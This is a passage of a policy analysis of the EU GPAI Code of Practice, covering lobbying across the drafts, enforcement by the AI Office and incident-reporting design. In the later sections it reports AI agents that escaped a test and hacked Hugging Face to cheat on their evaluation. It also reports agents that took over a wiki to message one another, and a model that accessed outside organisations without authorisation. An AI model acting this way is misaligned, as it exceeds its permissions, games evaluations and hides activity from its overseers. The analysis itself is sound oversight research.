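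The signatures were even more valuable to the Commission because it wanted to appear friendly to innovation and to calm relations with Washington. Nemitz and Oueslati write that some in the EU had made the signatures of large technology companies the "currency of the Code's success". At the Paris summit, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". When the Commission published the final text, she recommended it to providers as "aligned with their needs".

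Some of the companies' leverage may have come from bluffing. Nemitz and Oueslati describe a habit of complaining about a rule and then complying with it. Their example is Google, which once said it could not handle requests under the EU's right to be forgotten and now removes hundreds of thousands of items in response to them. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Softening a clause will not persuade a company that has decided to refuse for political reasons, so the Commission gains nothing from such a concession.

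By early August, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and Google had committed to signing while warning that the rules could slow AI in Europe. Chatham House concluded that many companies chose to sign rather than risk breaking the law or damaging their reputations. But the companies were responding to the final text, which followed what Benifei called "important concessions", so their signatures don't show whether they would have accepted a stricter one.

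## What changed in the Code from draft to draft

Model providers' better access to the chairs gave them an opportunity to influence the Code. The table traces five disputed provisions through the three published drafts and the final text to show what happened to the clauses providers cared about.

| Provision | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
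|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | One of six listed systemic risks | One of five listed risks | On the optional list | Not listed by name as a systemic risk, but part of a general duty to look for risks to fundamental rights |
| Other risks to fundamental rights | Providers "may identify" them | Providers "commit to considering" them | "For potential consideration" | Providers must analyse whether they are systemic |
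| Copyright checks on third-party datasets | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" | Get assurances, test them and sample the data if necessary | Try to find out whether the collector respected one type of opt-out | No separate check |
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only if the model may add risk or the provider lacks expertise | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required unless the model is similarly safe to one that already complies |
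| Serious incidents | Report incidents and near misses | Report incidents; near misses "encouraged" | Report both | Report incidents by set deadlines; near misses only as background |

Some of these provisions changed in providers' favor and others changed against them. Several clauses shifted first one way and then the other, so comparing only two versions can be misleading.

### Large-scale illegal discrimination

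The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that signatories had to treat as systemic: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. Its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept discrimination on the list but excluded deliberate misuse and lawful free expression from that category. The third draft let signatories choose whether to treat discrimination as a systemic risk.

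Google and Microsoft both wanted discrimination taken off the list. Corporate Europe Observatory found this request in identical words in their papers to member states, so lobbying is one possible explanation for the change.

Another possible explanation is the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A fairly simple model can discriminate against job applicants, so it is doubtful that discrimination fits this definition. The second draft had already described discrimination as a risk from "model propensities", which are tendencies rather than capabilities.

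The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, rejected this reading as too narrow. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's introductory text gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. According to CDT, the drafters also thought other laws were better suited to the problem.

The AI Office had its own doubts about the list of risks. In a note in the second draft, it suggested that the list might belong in official guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that don't sign the Code. Member states may also have had a say, since the chairs planned to meet their representatives in late January 2025, between the second and third drafts. But the companies were lobbying the same governments, so a request from a government could have originated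 with a company.

The change went the way the two companies wanted, which meets the second part of Carpenter and Moss's test. The first part is debatable, because the public may lose little if other laws deal with discrimination better. The third part requires evidence that the lobbying had an effect, and the legal argument could have produced the same result without the lobbying.

### Other risks to fundamental rights

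Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, compare all four versions for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. They report strong criticism of the second draft for dividing risks into two tiers and making serious concerns optional. But the first draft already had two tiers, and under it signatories "may identify" risks beyond the main six, such as large-scale surveillance. The second draft was firmer because it required signatories to consider privacy violations, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

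The main weakening came in the third draft, which listed such risks only "for potential consideration". Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The CAIDP, a policy research centre that took part in three of the working groups, complained that the draft was moving away from the spirit of the Act.

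The final text reversed part of this change. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, explains that providers have to list possible risks from five broad types, including fundamental rights. They then have to analyse whether each risk is systemic, record the process and publish a summary.

The final version still distinguishes between systemic risks, although Torchio and Goodger write that it no longer does. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Providers decide for themselves whether any other risk is systemic, so a company could go through the whole process and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to privacy.

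Even so, the last change went against what the industry wanted. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve European digital associations had called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and too heavy on reporting. The final text gave their members more to analyse. This doesn't look like capture, although the protest letter doesn't prove who caused the change any more than the companies' papers do in the case of discrimination.

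### Copyright checks on third-party datasets

AI companies collect some training data by crawling the web and get the rest from others. EU law allows copying for data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out. A common way to opt out is robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that crawlers should not visit.

The first draft asked providers to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for a dataset. Under the second draft, a provider had to seek assurances about the copyright status of the data and whether the supplier had obtained it lawfully, then examine whether those assurances were plausible. If they were inadequate, the provider had to analyse random samples.

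The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) removed most of this. It required the provider only to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt. Looking at the supplier's website could be enough. A supplier could pass the check even if its data came from pirated books, as long as its crawler had obeyed the pirate site's robots.txt.

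Accounts of the final text differ on third-party data. Lawyers at William Fry found that the text lacked safeguards against misuse of such data, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. Torchio and Goodger write that its crawling rules apply even to third-party datasets, but they also criticise those rules for covering only crawling. They may be thinking of crawlers that someone else runs on a provider's behalf, which the Code does cover. The final Code has no separate measure for ready-made datasets.

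Rightsholders had wanted the opposite:

- Rättighetsalliansen's *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, from a Swedish anti-piracy group, complained that each draft had diluted the copyright measures further.
- The German publishers' and booksellers' association, the Börsenverein (2025), said that the third draft settled open legal questions at authors' expense.

Bitkom, a German digital industry association, welcomed the Code's treatment of third-party datasets because it gave providers more legal certainty.

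Some groups outside the industry did not want stricter copyright rules. COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns for users' rights, was pleased that the third draft dropped a measure against model output that closely resembles protected works. But its *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI* (2025) called the focus on crawled data a "rather curious limitation", so the change to that focus had critics on both sides of the copyright debate.

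The Act doesn't explain the change well, because it requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law as a whole, and opt-outs are only one part of that law. The chairs of the copyright group described the third draft as simpler and clearer. Simplicity is a reasonable aim, since nobody can check billions of items one by one, but the second draft had already ruled out such checks and called only for checking samples.

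This is the clearest shift towards providers among the five provisions. It doesn't prove capture, because there is no direct evidence of who asked for it or why the chairs agreed. The public interest is also harder to define here than in aviation safety, since authors, readers and AI users want different things from copyright law.

### Outside evaluation of models

The chairs explain their changes in notes in the second draft, and the note on outside evaluation is the best evidence that providers' comments affected the text. The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment. Some participants wanted a stricter rule and others a voluntary one. Providers in particular argued that there were still few qualified evaluators, and feared that the measure would become "a de facto pre-approval regime".

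The chairs responded by limiting the duty to two situations. A provider needed outside assessment if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could rely on its own tests and explain why. It could also disagree with the assessors' conclusions.

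The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) changed the default again, requiring signatories to obtain an independent assessment before release unless the model "can be deemed sufficiently safe". At least one large provider then tried to have this requirement removed. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned lobbying paper, argues that the Code should encourage outside assessment but not require it. It cites an introductory passage in the Act that lets providers choose internal or external testing.

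The paper is almost certainly Microsoft's. Germany's public register of lobbying lists it in a record (Lobbyregister, 2025) with the same timestamp, to the second, as a change to the entry for Microsoft's German subsidiary (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025).

The chairs refused the request. The final Code requires outside evaluation of new models with systemic risk and gives evaluators free access to the most capable versions. Torchio and Goodger think the exemption for similarly safe models may rarely apply, because companies want each release to look different from the last. That seems optimistic, since a company can advertise a model as a great advance while telling the AI Office that it is no more dangerous than the previous one.

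The chairs kept a duty that a leading provider said went beyond the law, though they could easily have cited the Act as a reason to give way. This is strong evidence that providers did not control the text.

### Serious incidents and near misses

The first draft required signatories to report both serious incidents and near misses to the AI Office, but the second only "encouraged" them to report near misses. The chairs described this as an addition, made to resolve an inconsistency in the first draft, but it made near-miss reporting voluntary. They also told providers to concentrate on incidents that are easier to identify, such as deaths, damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. This gave less attention to violations of fundamental rights, which the Act also counts as serious incidents.

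Other parts of the second draft were more demanding. It specified what an incident report should contain, including a root cause analysis. Under the draft, reporting an incident was not an admission of wrongdoing, a provision similar to the protection that makes airline employees willing to report mistakes.

The duty to report near misses returned in the third draft. Microsoft asked the chairs in its paper to remove the duty, arguing that its scope was unclear and that the Act covers only confirmed incidents. The final chapter largely removes it. Providers must report a serious incident within a fixed time and include any related pattern of near misses, but they don't have to report a near miss on its own.

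Microsoft was right that the Act refers only to serious incidents, and this may be why the chairs agreed. The public still lost something valuable, because ASIAS works almost entirely from flights on which nobody was hurt, and an AI Office that learns of hazards only after serious harm cannot do the same. Microsoft got what it requested, but the legal explanation is at least as plausible as successful pressure, so the third part of the capture test remains unproven.

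### One provider's requests

Microsoft's paper lists what the company wanted late in the drafting, so it allows a wider check. Four of the company's main requests had clear outcomes.

| Request | Result in the final Code |
|---|---|
| Make outside evaluation optional | Refused |
| Take harmful manipulation off the main list of systemic risks | Refused |
| Remove adequacy assessments for individual models | Granted |
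| Remove near-miss reporting | Mostly granted |

The chairs' refusal to drop manipulation helps explain what happened to discrimination. Microsoft argued that manipulation depends on how a company uses a model, and that another part of the Act already bans the worst forms. The arguments against listing discrimination were much the same. But the second draft had described manipulation as a risk specific to advanced capabilities such as persuasion, so it fits the Act's definition better than discrimination does. The chairs seem to have applied the definition fairly consistently, even when a large provider objected.

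The adequacy assessments are more troubling. They would have required a provider to submit forecasts of a new model's capabilities and possible risks, along with plans for dealing with those risks, four weeks after notifying the AI Office of the model. Microsoft said training would usually be unfinished by then, so the information would be incomplete and misleading. It also pointed out that providers would cover the same subjects in a later report.

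That is useful technical information, and the chairs may have found it convincing. But the assessment would have given the AI Office a warning while there was still time to ask questions. Under the first draft, providers would also have sent their safety reports to the AI Office before making the decisions the reports were meant to inform. The second draft moved the deadline to deployment, and the final Code requires the full report only when the model is released. Torchio and Goodger call this dangerous because regulators may discover a risk too late.

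The evidence here comes closest to meeting all three parts of the test. The public has a definite interest in the regulator seeing evidence before a dangerous model is released, the text moved away from that interest, and a provider deliberately asked for part of the change. But there is no evidence that the request had an effect for reasons other than its merits, and outsiders cannot judge whether it did because of the secrecy of the last few months.

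The final text also removed the separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report risks to the AI Office. Microsoft had not asked for this removal in its paper. An EU whistleblower directive already covers people who report breaches of the Act, so the chairs may have thought the commitment unnecessary. But it would have given more protection than the directive does to workers who reported a serious risk that broke no rule.

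After publication, the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft among others, praised the Code's closer fit with the Act and its protection of trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The alliance still wanted a different timetable for carrying out the commitments.

### Did the drafters and companies analyse hazards together?

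The Code's drafters started with existing practices, international agreements, the Act, the consultation submissions and the first provider workshop, whereas CAST's teams start with accident reports that the regulator, airlines, manufacturers and unions all examine. The drafters listed six systemic risks in their first draft but still asked participants which criteria to use in deciding whether a risk is systemic.

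The second draft gave the criteria that the chairs said they had used. They fell into three groups:

- **The Act's definition:** the risk is specific to advanced capabilities and has a significant impact.
- **The nature of the harm:** it could spread quickly, set off other harms, be irreversible, or let a few people cause great damage.
- **Practical considerations:** major international reports recognise the risk, a provider can assess it, and companies or scientists have already shown how to assess at least part of it.

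These criteria are sensible, but the draft did not score any risk against them or explain how much each criterion counted, so readers cannot tell how discrimination compared with manipulation. The list of risks shrank from six to five mainly because the chairs merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight. It then fell to four when discrimination became optional.

CAST learned to rate how well a fix would work before discussing whether it was feasible. The Code's criteria instead combine how serious a risk is with how easy it is to assess, so a serious risk that nobody knows how to measure is less likely to be listed. Companies do much of the research on testing their own models, which gives their past research choices some influence over what counts as a systemic risk.

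The closest equivalent to CAST's scoring was a feedback form. *Provide your feedback to the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) asked participants to rate their opinion of each measure. These ratings can show which measures are popular, but not how much harm each would prevent. A provider might give a measure a low rating because it would be effective and expensive.

Providers contributed practical knowledge during consultation, which can prevent a rule from doing unintended harm. The first draft, for example, required companies to send the AI Office the same safety report they used internally. Some respondents warned that lawyers might then insist on approving research into risks before staff could begin it. The chairs removed the requirement and asked for the reasoning behind each decision instead.

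But this evidence was about how rules would work, not what models do. Microsoft's paper contains legal arguments, objections and proposed wording, with no test results or incident data. Providers may have presented such data in the closed workshops, but in their notes in the second draft, the chairs mostly attribute changes to what respondents wanted or found unclear.

CAST could study decades of crashes, but several of the Code's main risks, such as losing control of a powerful model, had no comparable record, so the drafters had to rely more on expert judgement. The safety chapter is therefore better described as independent experts' analysis, revised after consultation, than as a shared hazard analysis.

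The Code also lacks a measure of success like fatality risk. The second draft proposed performance indicators, but many counted paperwork, such as the percentage of identified risks for which a provider had defined an unacceptable level. After another 336 submissions, the third draft dropped all the indicators and relied on reporting instead.

### The exemption for energy data

One disputed clause, on energy use, reached the European Ombudsman. The Act requires providers to document how much energy their models use, or to give an estimate if they don't know the exact figure. The Code's first draft suggested including details such as the location and source of the energy and the estimated emissions. The final Code's documentation form lets a provider enter "N/A" for training energy if it cannot make an estimate because a computing or hardware supplier has not provided critical information.

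The Ombudsman's inquiry, case 3162/2025/MIK, concerns this exemption and whether the Code can be more lenient than the Act. The Commission says it may only judge the Code as a whole, which would mean it could not reject the clause on energy and approve the rest. The inquiry was still open in spring 2026.

The Commission's argument is understandable, since independent experts wrote the text and companies signed it as a package. But the argument also allows a weak clause to survive if the rest of the Code is good enough. Rejecting the whole Code in the summer of 2025 over one entry in a form would have left providers without guidance just as their legal duties began.

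The exemption doesn't change the law. The third draft's preamble stated that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the AI Office could still ask a signatory for an energy estimate. But the Office would have to be willing to demand more than the Code requires, despite its promise to focus on the Code when enforcing the Act.

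## The Code since signature: enforcement, incidents and shared hazard information

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until the AI Office gained that power on 2 August 2026. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company. The office began enforcement while two of the Code's signatories were explaining serious safety failures.

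### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. A newsletter on EU digital rules, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), had counted 29 signatories in February. The Commission warns that its list may lag behind new signatures, but that wouldn't explain a lower number. Either some companies left or the two counts include different companies.

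xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list.

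Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the AI Act. Outsiders can't yet tell how strictly the AI Office checks Meta's compliance, because the Commission has not named the companies it first questioned.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. This gave signatories some assurance that they could rely on it. But they judged only the Code's text, before anyone had evidence of how well its measures worked. The final safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also keeps the warning that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

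### The signatories' taskforce

In February 2026, the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, most signatories joined. Members discuss how to apply the Code, comment on guidance and exchange research findings. The taskforce must meet at least once a year and had met four times by mid-July.

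The taskforce is the closest thing in the EU to a standing safety team of AI companies and their regulator. Its members are all signatories of the Code, so it excludes Meta, which did not sign, and has no equivalent of the pilots' unions in CAST. It may gather the views of outsiders. The AI Office publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and a list of its members, which is more than participants in the drafting received.

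CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. The members discussed three subjects:

- how data on the way people use released models, and how the models behave, could help providers find risks that testing had missed;
- "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a provider might change its safety approach because a competitor has released a capable but potentially unsafe model;
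- what providers should tell rightsholders about their web crawlers.

The second subject is the most sensitive, because if each company may relax its safeguards when a rival does, one careless release can lower the standard for everyone. The AI Office told members that they should use clauses allowing this only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. It makes sense to discuss this with all the competitors present, since each needs some assurance about what the others will do. But the public also has an interest in how exceptional the circumstances must be, and nobody present has the job of representing the public.

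The meeting took place the day after the model-hosting platform Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and four days before OpenAI identified the agent as its own. CADE's summary doesn't mention any incident. The taskforce may have discussed incidents at other meetings, but there is no public sign that its members examine the same incident records, as members of a CAST analysis team do.

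Two other groups give outsiders a partial view of the AI Office's work. The Act's Advisory Forum met on 16 November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The office briefed it on enforcement and presented a review of technological developments that covered incidents. One of the forum's two chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, works for the European branch of CDT, the digital rights group that criticised the Code's third draft. A Scientific Panel of independent experts also advises the office. Both groups can question what the office tells them, but briefings are much less useful than the underlying records for finding the causes of incidents.

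### From cooperation to supervision

Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach in the first year, before August 2026, as "very cooperative" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). This is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because the office had no power to be strict at the time. Its actions since gaining that power are better evidence of its intentions.

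The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that, according to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The office also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The office chose them because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions.

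Virkkunen said the Commission did not send the safety requests to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. That makes sense if those companies had already given full answers. But it also means that a company on good terms with the office can avoid a formal request, and outsiders cannot compare its informal answers with other companies' written replies.

If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not replying. It can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or order specific measures.

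The Commission took a harder tone in September. Asked about OpenAI's agents, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

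By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their AI systems, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already volunteered documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. This is the best evidence so far that the office will not simply accept a company's own account.

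In November, the news outlet Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information. As Uuk summarises it, the Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- what they knew about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

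It is unclear whether this was a second round of questions or a fuller account of the October requests.

The Commission was preparing to open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

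### Can 36 people supervise the leading developers?

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By comparison, the FAA had 893 inspectors and analysts overseeing airlines in just the 26 field offices that the Inspector General surveyed for the 2013 audit of ASIAS. The AI Office has far fewer companies to oversee, so it doesn't need hundreds of inspectors. But its staff have to understand systems that change every few months, and developers can pay more than the Commission for the people who understand those systems best.

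Mätzler reports that the office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. A whistleblower can tell a small team where to look, as Bobby Boutris did for Congress in the Southwest case, which partly makes up for having few inspectors.

In the autumn of 2026, three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called for fuller enforcement in an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they asked the Commission to follow its information requests, if necessary, with every further step the Act allows: evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Their strongest argument is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should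 be able to verify those claims, for example about computing power and test results.

The history of the 737 MAX supports them. The FAA had formal authority over Boeing's design but knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. A recall power is similarly weak if the AI Office can't establish what a model does without asking its developer. But more staff would not settle whether the Act covers internal research. If a court decides it doesn't, even a large office could struggle to act on a failure like the one at Hugging Face.

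### What happens to an incident report

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, summarises the Code's deadlines for the initial report.

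| Type of incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The report then develops in stages:

1. The initial report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the model involved, the chain of events and the evidence. It also covers the company's response and anything it recommends that the authorities do.
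2. The provider updates the report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.
3. Within 60 days of resolving it, the provider sends a final report with an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or that someone got around. It adds related patterns, such as data on near misses.
4. The provider keeps its records for at least five years.

These reports will contain much of what a CAST analysis team would want if companies fill them in properly. But the findings don't go to other providers at any step. The AI Office could remove identifying details and present the lessons to the taskforce, but the Code doesn't require this, and the Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets. A developer with the same weakness may therefore learn about it only from the press.

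Companies that report receive little protection. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice. That assurance is much weaker than ASIAS's ban on using pooled data for punishment, because the AI Office can still investigate the events a company describes and fine it for what it finds.

That is defensible for serious incidents, just as an airline should not escape investigation after a crash because it reported the crash. But it is a poor way to learn about minor failures, because a company that volunteers one gets no immunity and may face more questions. Employees are better protected than their employers, since EU whistleblower law covers people who report breaches of the Act.

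### Three incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's failures in 2026 show how the reporting duty works in practice.

| Incident | What happened | Who found it | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, a software registry, May | Agents targeted the registry. Researchers say they tried to exploit a security flaw; OpenAI could not confirm this. | Independent security researchers | None by mid-September, according to the Commission |
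| A dormant German wiki, spring | Agents took it over for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict |
| Hugging Face, July | Models escaped a test environment through an unknown flaw in other software, then broke into the platform to cheat on their evaluation | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI identified its models five days later | Yes |

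The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters as reporting that the Commission confirmed receiving a report on the wiki incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so even if The Next Web is right, outsiders can't judge whether the report met the Act's standard.

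In all three cases, someone outside OpenAI drew attention to the problem. Requiring providers to report the problems they notice doesn't help with problems they miss, and helps little if they keep quiet about those they find. According to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly.

The law also leaves gaps. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since the one undisputed report concerned the company's most serious known failure. The Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm, and the wiki takeover caused no measurable harm. The Next Web points out that a model can behave in ways nobody intended without triggering any deadline.

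Another gap concerns unreleased models. The Next Web notes that the Act's duties for providers attach once a model is on the market, and OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach mainly to an internal research model. However, a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved in the attack. Recital 115 of the Act also refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, which suggests that lawmakers did not intend the duties to begin only at release. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves, so it remains unclear whether the duties apply before release.

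Legal scholars have drawn similar conclusions. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, but that similar incidents may not have to be reported in future. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use the same case to argue for better information-sharing requirements.

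Other developers could learn from the breach mainly because it became public. OpenAI published accounts of it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August. Anyone can read public reports, including small companies and academics who would never be admitted to a confidential pool. But these reports depend on the company's willingness to publish, and are less likely when nobody outside the company has discovered the failure. In September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster.

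### What developers already share

The main industry arrangement belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes an information-sharing agreement whose signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities that could compromise a model's safety or security;
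- threats involving unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society.

The agreement shows that competitors will agree to share some hazard information, and it includes Meta, which the EU's taskforce does not. But it is limited to national security and public safety risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so it may not cover an agent that misleads its users or takes over an abandoned website. The Future of Life Institute found that the details of how companies implement and use the agreement were unclear, so outsiders cannot tell whether members exchange detailed reports every week or have hardly used it. Because the regulator is not a party, the agreement is cooperation within the industry, not a safety partnership.

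In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of questions in tests designed to provoke false statements, while its own reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

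Such an exchange has an advantage over self-testing, because a rival has no reason to overlook a weakness and may run tests the developer never thought of. But each company saw only how the other's models behaved in a laboratory, not the other's incident records. Both companies also had to consent, and a company can refuse when a result might be embarrassing. A regular programme with fixed tests and a duty to publish would be more informative.

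The heads of leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in September 2026 to strengthen their safety efforts, according to Euractiv. Anthropic's chief executive had earlier called for coordination on better standards. The agreement shows some sense of common interest, but it did not create a pool of data.

The AI Office has borrowed from other industries in a more limited way. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), a study of who should be responsible for systemic risk inside a company. The study draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist for dividing up four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. This approach resembles the safety management systems that US airlines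 must run. It may help each company catch its own mistakes, but it doesn't let companies learn from each other's mistakes.

### Proposals for an aviation-style system

By July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The article finds that existing proposals make conflicting design choices because they have different goals. A regulator that wants to hold companies to account needs names and the power to punish. But punishment discourages candid reports, and a system meant for learning about hazards needs as many of those as possible.

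The legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis has proposed dealing with this conflict as aviation does, by separating safety reports from liability. In EU aviation, Regulation 376/2014 already does this. It requires pilots, engineers and others to report certain events, and lets them report other hazards voluntarily. Authorities collect the reports in a European database and may not use them to assign blame or liability. Employees lose their protection if they broke the rules deliberately or were grossly negligent.

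At present, the AI Office receives providers' reports and can also open cases against them. A reporting system for AI could instead have two channels. Serious incidents would still go to the AI Office, with penalties for concealment. Near misses and unexplained behaviour would go to a separate body with no power to fine anyone, just as US airlines' data go to MITRE rather than the FAA. This body would look for patterns and pass on warnings without naming the company.

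Separating reports from liability could leave victims without evidence. After an AI incident, most of the evidence may be in the developer's own logs, whereas investigators of an aircraft accident have the wreckage, radar tracks and air traffic control recordings as well as the airline's reports. If the law protected everything a company submitted, it could shield damaging logs by attaching them to a report. The protection should therefore cover the report and its analysis, but not the underlying records, which victims and regulators could still demand.

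Regulators can also give too much protection to companies that disclose problems. Southwest kept voluntarily disclosing the same recurring problem, and the FAA kept accepting the disclosures. An AI developer that reports the same kind of escape three times should not get the same treatment as one that reports it once. Mills's point that disclosure depends on the threat of a penalty also applies to AI developers. The possible EU investigations may make them more cautious about what they volunteer, but they also make concealing problems riskier.

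In its report on a dialogue in Athens, The Future Society (2026) gives a different reason for collecting incident data. Governments can define "red lines", or limits that AI systems should never cross, in theory, but they need evidence from real incidents to refine and enforce them. The drafters of the Code had to choose systemic risks largely by expert judgement, so a record of incidents would also help with revising that list.

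### Obstacles to pooling

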